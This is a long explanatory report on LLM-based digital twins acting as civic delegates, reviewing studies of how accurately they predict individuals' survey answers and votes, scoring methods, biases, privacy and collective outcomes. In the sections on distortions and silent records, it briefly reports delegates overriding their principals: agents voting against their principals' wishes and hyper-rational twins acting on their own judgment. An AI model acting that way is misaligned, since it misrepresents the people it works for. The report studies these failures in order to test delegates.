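| 38 | 74.8% | 0.362 | 71.7% | 0.299 |
| 220 | 70.5% | 0.337 | 70.7% | 0.359 |
| 402 | 75.5% | 0.454 | 73.5% | 0.468 |
| 584 | 77.2% | 0.542 | 75.3% | 0.565 |
| 766 | 78.8% | 0.502 | 76.7% | 0.590 |

The 78.8% accuracy and the r of 0.590 are the study's best results, but they come from different models. Averaged over all the methods, most of the improvement came between 220 and 584 items. The last quarter of the answers added about one percentage point of accuracy and almost nothing to r. Gemma's r fell in the version shown here. Choosing questions at random worked as well as ranking them by entropy, so the number of questions answered mattered more than which of these two methods chose them.

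Raw answers generally worked better than a written summary. With all the information included, they gave higher accuracy for every model, by up to 9.8 percentage points. For example, one person was asked whether she gets annoyed when others take attention away from her, and chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. The summary included only that she does not get annoyed, so the twin had no information about how strongly she had answered. Raw answers took up about 14,900 tokens of the prompt, compared with 5,400 for the summary.

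Reasoning barely changed accuracy, but it raised r by 0.073 for Qwen and 0.036 for Gemma. It did not help Ministral overall. With reasoning, the models took 3 to 21 times as long to answer, which may be acceptable for a few important votes.

A Qwen twin with no personal information scored 65% to 66%. The same version with all the personal information scored 76.2%, so most of its accuracy came from predicting how people usually answer. The personal information helped most on questions where the usual answer was often the wrong prediction.

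The test also differed from predicting political opinions, because nearly two thirds of the held-back questions concerned migration and integration, housing, employment or income, and only seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. One fact about a person's home or job often implies another, but their opinion on parking may reveal little about their opinion on buses.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found much smaller gains from personal information in American data. The researchers subtracted the average answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions. If residents rate the high-street closure 60 out of 100 on average and the nurse rates it 20, her difference is −40, and a useful delegate has to predict that difference. In data from 18 studies, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the variation in these differences with no information about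 the person, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the person's full earlier survey record.

In a second dataset, the model captured about a quarter of the lasting, question-specific differences between people on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the records lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it.

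The best-supported design for a civic delegate puts a person's original answers in the prompt and favours questions close to the coming decisions. Few residents would answer 584 questions for their town council, so the German result is mainly useful to organisations that already hold such answers. They would still need each person's permission to use them this way.

### Prompting or fine-tuning

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, the stage that turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into a helpful assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how this stage affects how well models imitate people. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments. They measured how much probability each model gave to these responses.

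Post-trained models nearly always matched people less well than the base models they came from. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations after training to follow instructions and 0.14 after training to reason. These effects are small, but the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. The post-trained models also answered more consistently, but this did not fully explain the drop. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite what the models had learned about the shortcuts and biases in human decisions.

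Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers made almost no difference in these experiments. That doesn't contradict the German results, because the tasks were very different. In one of these experiments, people judged whether strings of letters were English words, and knowing someone's nationality and education is little help in predicting their answers.

Fine-tuning on human behaviour can reverse the loss. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in many earlier experiments, matched people better on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. But it learned what people tend to do, not what one person would do. Ahn and colleagues examined a GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers. Its predictions had become more varied but not more accurate about individuals. Their spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while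 the part of the variation the model explained through question-specific differences fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. For a smaller fine-tuned model, that part fell from 5.7 to 0.5.

Fine-tuning was clearly useful in Brazil, where the untuned models always picked the first option. It also helped the Habermas Machine predict people's rankings. But fine-tuning may improve the group's results while making individual delegates worse, so a builder should test a fine-tuned model on the individuals it will represent.

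A delegate that drafts and argues still needs an assistant's skills. One solution is to use separate models for prediction and writing, as the Habermas Machine does. The writing model must then stick to the predicted position, including any uncertainty about it.

### When the record is silent or contradictory

By default, assistants tend to fill gaps with confident answers. Fell's agents always took a side, and they gave "strong" answers much more often than the people they represented.

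Su and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't enough to make a delegate quote something from the record that supports its vote, and abstain if it can't. They had a model search the transcripts without seeing anyone's answers or any predictions, and it found something relevant in 52% of cases. GPT-5's predictions were right 43% of the time in those cases and 41% in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 9 of the 782 cases contained an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question. The delegate should be allowed to vote for the closure if the nurse has said she would accept one that ends at eight, but not if she has only said that she values community.

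The builder can also check the delegate by repeating the question with the options in reverse order. Some of the Brazilian models gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time. A delegate whose vote depends on the order has no usable prediction and should abstain. Another check is to ask the question without the personal record. If the answer stays the same, it may be only the model's default position, although the nurse could still agree with it.

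Asking the principal is usually better than any of these methods. In the data that Ahn and colleagues used, a person's earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of the lasting, question-specific differences between people, while the model captured about 10%. One direct question about the closure may therefore be more useful than an hour of questions about the nurse's values. Su and colleagues likewise advise against letting agents make value-laden choices without checking with the principal.

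The right way to handle a contradiction depends on its cause. The nurse's new shifts make what she said about driving home at night out of date, so the delegate should store the date with every statement and use the latest fact. Her wishes for a quiet street and for evening parking may both be current, and only she can say which matters more. The delegate should keep both statements, along with the questions that prompted them, and ask her. A summary that reconciled them would hide the conflict. Corrections need the same care, because a correction may apply only to the case that prompted it, as happened with the energy tariffs in Fell's study.

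If the principal doesn't reply, the delegate can report its uncertainty instead of casting a whole vote. Suppose 100 delegates each think there is a 60% chance that their principal would vote yes. If each votes yes, the result is 100 to 0. If the decision mechanism adds up the probabilities instead, the result is 60 to 40, which is what the principals' own votes would give on average if the probabilities are accurate. Builders have to check those probabilities against real answers.

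Abstention avoids casting a false vote in someone's name, but it can distort the result when some people's votes are harder to predict. If delegates predicted the votes of conservatives and non-graduates less accurately, as the Brazilian models did, a rule of abstaining when a prediction is uncertain would leave out those people's votes more often. The organisers should publish abstention rates by group and contact people in the worst-predicted groups first.

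### The privacy cost

A delegate's record can become very personal even if its designer tries to prevent that. Fell designed the survey to avoid sensitive information, but some participants insisted on adding their health conditions, political affiliations or past homelessness. One wanted a health condition included because it explained their spending on heating. Most participants said they would share more data if it made the agent better. Fell warned participants about the risks, used only a university-approved system that did not train on their information, and published none of the data.

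*AI and My Values* (2026) describes how hard it is to get good information from people without probing so aggressively that they feel their privacy has been violated. Su and colleagues warn that detailed personal stories could be used for profiling, and Gudiño-Rosero warns of surveillance. The Swiss agents avoid part of this problem because they use politicians' public records and need no data from citizens.

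A political profile carries a further risk. Anyone who obtains it can ask the delegate how its principal would vote on questions she has not yet been asked, and a secret ballot would not protect her from that. They could also try thousands of arguments on the delegate to find one that might persuade her.

The German twins were most accurate when they used raw answers, but raw answers also reveal more than a summary. Kinzinger and Hartmann's data licence ruled out closed commercial models, so they ran open ones on a single graphics processor of their own. A town or a trusted organisation could do the same to avoid sending residents' records to an AI company. It could also collect less data. The interview results suggest that leaving out the nurse's life story would reduce accuracy on the closure only slightly, so the council could ask her just about evening access, parking and noise, and delete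 her answers after the vote unless she wants her delegate to keep them.

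## Checking the delegate against the person's own answers

The most direct way to check a delegate is to withhold some of the person's answers, have the delegate predict them, and count the errors. Researchers have done this with digital twins of several thousand people, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One team found that twins can predict survey answers nearly as accurately as people repeat their own answers. Another found that a twin with 500 of a person's answers in its prompt is hardly more accurate than one given only demographic facts. The teams tested different questions and scored the predictions differently.

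### Scoring a prediction

Accuracy on a numerical scale depends on how far the prediction is from the real answer:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Kinzinger and Hartmann used this partial-credit score, which gives 0.833 to a prediction one point off on a seven-point scale. For a yes/no question, average accuracy is the share of correct predictions.

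Partial credit can give poor predictions fairly high scores. If people's answers are spread evenly over the seven points, random guesses score 0.62 on average and predicting 4 for everyone scores 0.71. A small error can also reverse a vote. On a six-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", predicting 4 for someone who answered 3 scores 0.8 but counts her as in favour when she is against.

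Normalised accuracy is accuracy divided by test-retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again weeks later. If the nurse repeats 80% of her answers and her delegate predicts 72% of them, its normalised accuracy is 0.90. The division accounts for the difficulty of predicting answers that the nurse keeps changing. But it raises every score, especially for the least consistent people. A delegate that predicts only 45% of a person's answers also scores 0.90 if that person repeats 50% of them.

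Test-retest consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a delegate's accuracy either. Suppose the nurse would say yes to a question on four days out of five, at random. Her answers on two different days would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a delegate that always said yes would match her answer 80% of the time.

It is more informative to place the delegate between a simple baseline and the person's own consistency:

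share of the gap closed = (delegate − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

If predicting the most common answer for everyone is right 60% of the time, the delegate that scores 72% has closed 12 of the 20 points between that baseline and the nurse's 80% consistency. The delegate therefore scores 0.60 on this measure, compared with 0.90 when its accuracy is divided by the nurse's consistency.

Researchers use two other measures to check whether the delegates can tell people apart, because the scores above don't show this. One is the correlation r across people for one question, as in the German study. The other is the ratio of spreads, which is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers. In the table, four residents rate the high-street closure from 1 to 7, and three sets of delegates predict their ratings.

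| | Nurse | Shopkeeper | Cyclist | Teacher | Average | Accuracy | r | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' own ratings | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | | | |
| Same prediction for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone two points too high | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Right ratings, wrong people | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

The delegates that predict 3 for everyone have the highest accuracy, although their predictions don't distinguish between residents. Their correlation is strictly undefined, but researchers usually count it as zero. The delegates that are two points too high have a perfect correlation, but they make a group that leans against the closure appear to lean in favour. Those in the last row reproduce the group's average and spread exactly, but badly misrepresent the nurse and the teacher.

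A ratio of spreads close to 1 is not always a good sign. When a delegate is unsure, predicting near the average minimizes its expected squared error, so good predictions vary less than real answers. If r is only 0.2, squared error is smallest when the predictions have a fifth of the real answers' spread. Widening the spread can make delegates look more individual without matching people's answers any better, as happened with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that Ahn and colleagues examined.

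Researchers can also calculate the correlation between the delegate's answers and one person's answers across questions. Suppose the nurse rates new street trees 7, later buses 5 and higher parking charges 1, and the average resident rates them 6, 4 and 2. A delegate that gave the average resident's ratings would have a correlation of 0.98 with the nurse's, because the nurse and the average resident both prefer trees to parking charges. It would also do well for most other residents, without using any information about them as individuals.

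### Twins built from interviews

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

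An earlier version of the study, run on GPT-4o, reported normalised accuracies of 0.74 from demographics, 0.83 from interviews and 0.86 from interviews and survey answers together. In November 2026, the researchers replaced these with results from Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how many of 150 survey questions the twins predicted correctly. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

| Information about the person | Correct answers | Normalised accuracy | Gap closed |
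|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

Demographics gave a normalised accuracy of 0.76, but they were only about one percentage point better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interviews and survey answers improved accuracy more. Combining them helped because interviews were better for predicting answers about people's background, work and religion, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes.

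When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, the twins still got 67.1% of the answers right, keeping about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. The remaining fragments came from all parts of a two-hour conversation, so they are not quite equivalent to a 24-minute interview.

The personality results show that correlations can make predictions look more accurate than they are. Twins built from demographics reached r = 0.73 on the five personality traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, no better than predicting the average score for everyone. With interviews and survey answers, r rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 0.47.

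In the economic games, personal information made little difference to accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.28 when the prediction for every person was simply the average choice. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The twins tended to choose whatever would earn the most money, while many people were more generous.

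The twins' opinions also followed political ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among twins built from demographics, and 0.38 among twins built from interviews and survey answers. A delegate with this fault might correctly infer that the nurse is left-leaning, but then attribute left-wing opinions to her on matters where she disagrees with the left.

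Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it. Other academics can request the survey answers and the twins' predictions, but the interviews remain private, so outsiders cannot build their own twins from them.

### The Columbia mega-study

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset that anyone can use to build and test twins. They asked each of 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions over several weeks, in four sessions that took nearly two and a half hours altogether. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. The others covered demographics, reasoning ability, financial choices and well-known experiments on biases in judgement.

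The researchers held back the bias experiments and 40 shopping decisions, and repeated them two to four weeks after participants first answered. Participants' second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.7%. The twins' accuracy was about 72%, or 0.88 when divided by the participants' own accuracy. However, the researchers did not compare them with twins given only demographic facts.

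Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Of those invited, 1,784 took part in at least one study. GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, then answered the same questions.

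| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average r across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of about 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and demographics could easily be chance. The full record did improve the correlation, so it helped the twins rank people. Peng and colleagues show how correlation can improve without accuracy, using an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the full twins get the order right. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 means that the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

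Correlations were lower still on political topics. The twins were also better at ranking people than at predicting their actual answers, which is a problem for a delegate that casts votes. Knowing that the nurse is more opposed to the closure than the teacher is does not settle whether either would vote against it.

In the preprint of the mega-study, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model or the personal data limited the twins' accuracy. They trained a conventional machine-learning program on the full records of up to 650 participants and their answers to each new question. Its predictions for other participants still had a correlation below 0.29 with their actual answers. The records probably contained little information about these topics, so a better language model could have improved the predictions only to a limited extent. The twins' correlation was about the same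 as the program's when it was trained on about 180 people's answers, which makes the twins useful when nobody has answered a question yet.

Changing the model did not help much either. The researchers tried GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. Newer models might do better, though they would work from the same records.

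### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five distortions. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis, but Park and colleagues have since tested for most of these distortions in their own data.

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers stayed too close to what the model would say about anyone, a distortion they call insufficient individuation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of a model with no personal information and by 0.252 from the real person's. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

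These distances somewhat exaggerate the problem, because people's answers include chance variation that no twin can predict. In the original dataset, people's repeated answers were about 0.18 apart. Park and colleagues found that richer data can reverse the pattern. Their demographic twins agreed with a generic model 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

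The Columbia twins were also prone to stereotyping. They were only 0.132 away from twins given just the 14 demographic facts, even though they were also given hundreds of other answers. A delegate like this would treat the nurse much like any other woman of her age, income and party. In Park and colleagues' study, twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic prediction.

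The twins in the Columbia study trusted others more than the people they represented did, and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more comfortable with hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. These ideological biases did not all follow party lines. When Park and colleagues checked 92 questions related to political ideology, they found almost no overall shift to the left or right. That is reassuring about party politics, but a delegate could still favour a council's plan for automated cameras more than the person it represents does. Fell's agents made a similar error when they supported slowing down car charging against their principals' wishes.

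Another distortion is hyper-rationality, in which twins know more and reason more correctly than people do. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found an example in twins they built from the Twin-2K-500 data. In one question, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number, which usually influences their guess. Twins run on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases.

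In politics, hyper-rationality could unintentionally turn a delegate that follows a person's instructions into a trustee that uses its own judgment. A model that has read the council's traffic study may vote as though the nurse it represents had read it too. The interviews did not fix this problem in Park and colleagues' economic games, where agents built from the richest data were as far from people's behaviour as agents given only demographics.

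Twins can also imitate human irrationality when they recognise the test. The Columbia twins tended strongly to keep a preselected option in a famous published experiment, but not in an unpublished one. A test of well-known questions can therefore overstate how well twins will handle new ones.

### Who gets a worse delegate

The remaining distortion is representation bias, which means that twins are less accurate for some groups than for others. In the Columbia study, they were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle.

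Park and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups on the General Social Survey. The table gives these gaps in percentage points.

| Groups defined by | Demographic twins | Twins with interviews and survey answers | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

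Richer data reduced all three gaps to about the size of the differences in people's own consistency, or smaller. Interviews alone were less effective and left a 6.9-point gap by ideology. The gap by religious attendance, however, grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points with richer data. Gaps by gender were always below one point.

If members of one group are less likely to repeat their own answers when asked again, that inconsistency explains some of the gap in delegate accuracy between groups. The gap still matters in a vote, because delegates will miscast that group's votes more often. The direction of the errors also matters, and the size of the gap doesn't show it. Errors that are as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it may partly cancel out within a group, but errors that all lean towards the model's default position will not.

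These studies may also miss the people who would be hardest to represent. Only 2.3% of Park and colleagues' participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%. In the Twin-2K-500 project, 18% of those who completed the first session did not complete all four. People with little spare time, such as a nurse who works nights, might well be among those who dropped out, and they are the people a civic delegate is supposed to help.

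### Why the two studies disagree

The biggest difference is how closely the test questions resembled the information the twins had. Park and colleagues used survey answers and interviews about people's lives and opinions to predict other survey answers on the same topics. The Columbia twins mostly had results from personality and reasoning tests, and had to predict reactions to things like hiring algorithms. When Park and colleagues tested their twins on economic games, which were further from the source material, personal information also stopped improving the predictions. The same explanation fits Su and colleagues' study, where hour-long interviews failed to predict responses to moral dilemmas.

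The studies also scored answers differently. Park and colleagues required an exact match on the General Social Survey, where random guessing was right 35% of the time. The Columbia study gave partial credit, so random answers scored 0.629, which left much less room for good predictions to stand out. But scoring cannot fully explain the difference in results, since the full record also improved the correlations only modestly.

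Peng and colleagues point out that they calculated correlations across people for each question, while Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds for the same twins, using several recent models. Across people, most correlations were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Across questions, they were medium to large, so readers could reach opposite conclusions depending on which kind they saw.

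The interviews may also have covered the test questions. The Columbia preprint raised this doubt, noting that outsiders could not tell how separate the two sets of questions were. Park and colleagues have since compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped. The interviews still contained direct answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

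If a nurse mentioned her opinion of parking charges in the interview, her delegate should use it to answer questions about them. But the delegate's accuracy on such questions shouldn't be expected to hold for subjects the interview didn't cover.

The models' training data may also have included published results of the General Social Survey. This could help them predict how Americans usually answer, but it would help demographic twins just as much, so it probably doesn't explain why twins with interviews and survey answers were right 12 percentage points more often than demographic twins.

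Together, the results support using a delegate on issues close to those the person has already discussed. They give little reason to trust a delegate that has only a general description of the person's character, even a detailed one.

### A test for a political delegate

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs large international dialogues about AI, tests how well models predict the opinions of particular populations. This test would not be enough to check a delegate, because it checks predictions about groups instead of individuals. Under CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model receives a group's profile, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and the group's answers to some earlier questions. It then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new question. CIP scores how accurate the predictions are, whether they improve with new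 information, and whether they are equally good for different populations.

Very poor delegates can still get a perfect score on this test. Suppose 60% of a group supports the closure, and a town assigns yes votes to a random 60% of the group's delegates. The total is right, but only 52% of the delegates vote as their principals would (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The test is useful for detecting a model that misunderstands a whole population, but the town would also have to check individual delegates.

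The town could recruit 300 residents and ask each of them 30 questions about the closure and similar local decisions, such as bus lanes, parking charges and outdoor seating. Each delegate would get 20 of its principal's answers and predict the ten held back. The testers would have to keep near-duplicate questions out of the held-back set, as Park and colleagues did, and stop changing the delegates before the test began. Local questions are useful here because the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. If the delegates will also rate draft proposals, as generative social choice requires, some of the held-back questions should ask residents to rate drafts.

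The town should give the same ten questions to delegates that know only each resident's demographics, and measure how often the most common answer is right. The residents should answer again two weeks later. Suppose the most common answer is right 62% of the time, the demographic delegates 64%, and the full delegates 71%, while residents repeat their own answers 82% of the time. The full delegates have then closed 9 of the 20 points between the most common answer and the residents' consistency. They are also 7 points more accurate than the demographic delegates, which is the benefit residents get for handing over their personal information.

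For questions that lead to a vote, the main score should be whether the delegate chooses the same side as its principal, with no partial credit. If the delegates report probabilities, the town can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability of a yes vote and the principal's actual vote, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the principal votes no, a delegate that gave a 90% chance of yes scores 0.81, while one that gave a 60% chance scores 0.36, so the measure penalises false confidence.

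The town should publish these results by group, including each group's retest consistency and whether its delegates' errors lean in one direction. To do this, it may need to make an extra effort to recruit people who rarely answer surveys, and pay them for their time. If the delegates for residents without degrees are no better than the demographic baseline, a good average for the town does not justify using them for those residents.

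Ten questions are too few to judge one person's delegate. A delegate that is right 70% of the time in the long run will get five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, and nine or more about as often. The town can learn whether this kind of delegate works on this kind of question. To find out whether her own delegate works, the nurse would have to keep comparing its predictions with her answers as new decisions come up. This would also show changes in her life that a test from last year would miss.

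The nurse should also judge the delegate herself. Preferably, she would answer first and then see two unlabelled responses in random order, one from her delegate and one from a delegate that knows only her demographics. If she can't tell which one better represents her, her delegate may have learned little about her that matters. Just asking whether she agrees with the delegate's reasons would be a worse test, because Fell's participants sometimes preferred their agents' well-written answers to their own. CIP proposes a more demanding standard, a "Volitional Turing Test", in which a person could not distinguish the agent's choices from their own.

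The delegate should not vote for the nurse if she rejects it, however well it scored. Even with her approval, it should not vote for her if it does poorly on her held-back answers, unless she has deliberately chosen a different standard, as the shelter director did. In such cases, the testers should check whether the delegate applies the person's rule correctly to new cases.

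## Checking whether the collective decision stays the same

Even if a town's delegates usually vote as its residents would, they could still produce the wrong result. Suppose delegates vote for all 100 residents on whether to close the high street, which 45 residents want closed and 55 want open.

If the delegates misread 20% of the residents on each side, they turn 9 yes votes into no and 11 no votes into yes. The count becomes 47 yes to 53 no, so the street still stays open, as the majority wanted.

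Now suppose they misread 20% of the no-voters but only 5% of the yes-voters. On average, yes loses 2.25 votes and gains 11. Accuracy rises to 86.75%, but the count is 53.75 yes to 46.25 no, so the town closes the street against the wishes of most residents.

The general formula is:

counted yes share = y(1 − a) + (1 − y)b

Here y is the true yes share, a is the share of yes-voters the delegates misread, and b is the share of no-voters they misread. If a and b are equal and below one half, the expected count moves towards 50% without crossing it. This protects the result only when a simple majority decides. If the closure needed two thirds and 70 of 100 residents wanted it, delegates that misread 20% of each side would cast 62 votes in favour, and the proposal would fail.

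The result also depends on the size of the electorate. With 100 residents and independent errors of 20% on each side, chance would give the closure a majority about one time in five. This would almost never happen in a town of 10,000 with the same split. When errors are lopsided, a larger electorate instead makes the wrong result more certain. Lopsided errors are likely if delegates that know little about their principals fall back on the model's default position, as the trustees in Fulay and colleagues' experiment often did.

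### Errors in real electorates

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) compared predicted and reported votes in three American presidential elections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B predicted each person's vote from six facts: race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The samples ranged from 1,978 to 5,141 people who had voted for one of the two main candidates. Errors in the table are in percentage points of the Democratic share, and a minus sign means the model predicted too few Democratic votes.

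| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, votes predicted correctly | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Claude, size of error for all voters | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Claude, error for men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Claude, error for women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| Llama, votes predicted correctly | 79% | 82% | 85% |
| Llama, size of error for all voters | 8.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama, error for men | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |

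For the 2016 election, Claude's errors about men and women almost cancelled out, so its predicted national total was nearly perfect. The same predictions would have been inaccurate for an organisation whose members were mostly men. Llama's error for the 2012 election favoured the Republican candidate and was large enough to reverse an election in which the winner had 58% of the vote.

Running the model again does not fix this. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so a majority vote among the runs kept its mistakes. Qi and colleagues also tried replacing each voter's predicted vote with a probability, the share of runs that predicted a Democratic vote, and adding those up. This changed no group's error by more than 1.5 points. Adding up probabilities helps only when they reflect real uncertainty, and five identical answers always give a probability of 0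 or 1, even when the answer is wrong.

Changing the information in the profile had larger effects. In 2020, leaving out gender cut Claude's largest error for a gender group from 10.7 to 6.2 points, and leaving out education cut its largest error for an education group from 10.9 to 3.9 points. But leaving out race moved Claude's estimate for Black voters from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. None of these changes moved Claude's accuracy by more than half a point, so a builder who checked only accuracy would have missed these effects.

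An instruction to be fair also backfired. Qi and colleagues told Claude to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. Its error for Native American voters in 2020 then rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though the sample included only 89 of them. The instruction probably made the model more likely to treat each person as a typical member of a group.

Delegates with fuller records may be less biased, but a long record doesn't guarantee this. An early version of the Columbia study, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), reports that the twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of 164 outcomes. Predictions can still improve an estimate of group opinion when few people have answered. In Brazil, Gudiño-Rosero found that they helped with samples of less than 30%.

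### Many delegates on one model

A town would probably run all its delegates on the same model, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much this reduces the benefit of numbers. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a factual question was true. The correlation between any two copies' errors, ρ, was about 0.70. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth:

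N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents, N_eff is 1.4. Adding more agents hardly helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4 here. Groups of 5 to 40 agents were right between 66% and 70% of the time, no better than one agent.

Those agents represented nobody and all answered the same question. Delegates work from different records and often have different right answers, so their errors should be less correlated. But even a weak correlation matters in a large electorate. By the formula, if ρ were only 0.05, the errors of 10,000 delegates would average out no better than those of 20 independent ones.

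Part of the correlation comes from post-training. In one family of models, it rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers people rate more highly. The base models that Binz and colleagues found more humanlike might therefore make less uniform delegates, although none of these studies tested that.

Using several companies' models helps somewhat. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between models from different families, so ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Larger models may be more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When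 two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

A mixture of models is more useful where their default positions differ. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) describes how models voted on 48 Swiss referendums when they weren't representing anyone. Grok voted yes on only 3 and Mistral on 8, and each rejected progressive proposals about as often as conservative ones. No other model leaned significantly towards yes or no. If a town ran every delegate on Grok, the delegates with little information about the people they represent might vote against almost any change, including the closure. Spreading them over several models would reduce that tendency.

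### Judging delegates by the outcome

Since individual accuracy can mislead, a tester could compare the decisions themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a definition of this kind at a workshop in 2023 and posted the paper two years later: Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They treat a collective decision as a series of steps. The participants say or do something, the decision mechanism responds, and after the last step there is an outcome. Each participant i has a payoff gᵢ, a number for how much they like that outcome. The delegates represent their principals if

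E[gᵢ(outcome) | principals take part] = E[gᵢ(outcome) | delegates take part]

where E is the average over everything that chance might change, such as the wording a language model happens to choose.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a delegate need not say exactly what its principal would say, with the same probability, in every situation, because much of what people say does not affect the decision. The nurse might write "I can't get home if the road's shut at nine", and her delegate might write that she needs evening access by car. If the mediator responds to both in the same way, the difference in wording does not matter.

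They also call copying too weak, because a delegate that is slightly wrong at each step can end up far from where its principal would have been. A delegate that replies correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting through ten exchanges without a mistake, and one mistake can change what the others say next. This objection applies only to imperfect copies, since they prove that a perfect copy always produces the same expected payoffs. In practice every copy is imperfect, so testing single replies is not enough.

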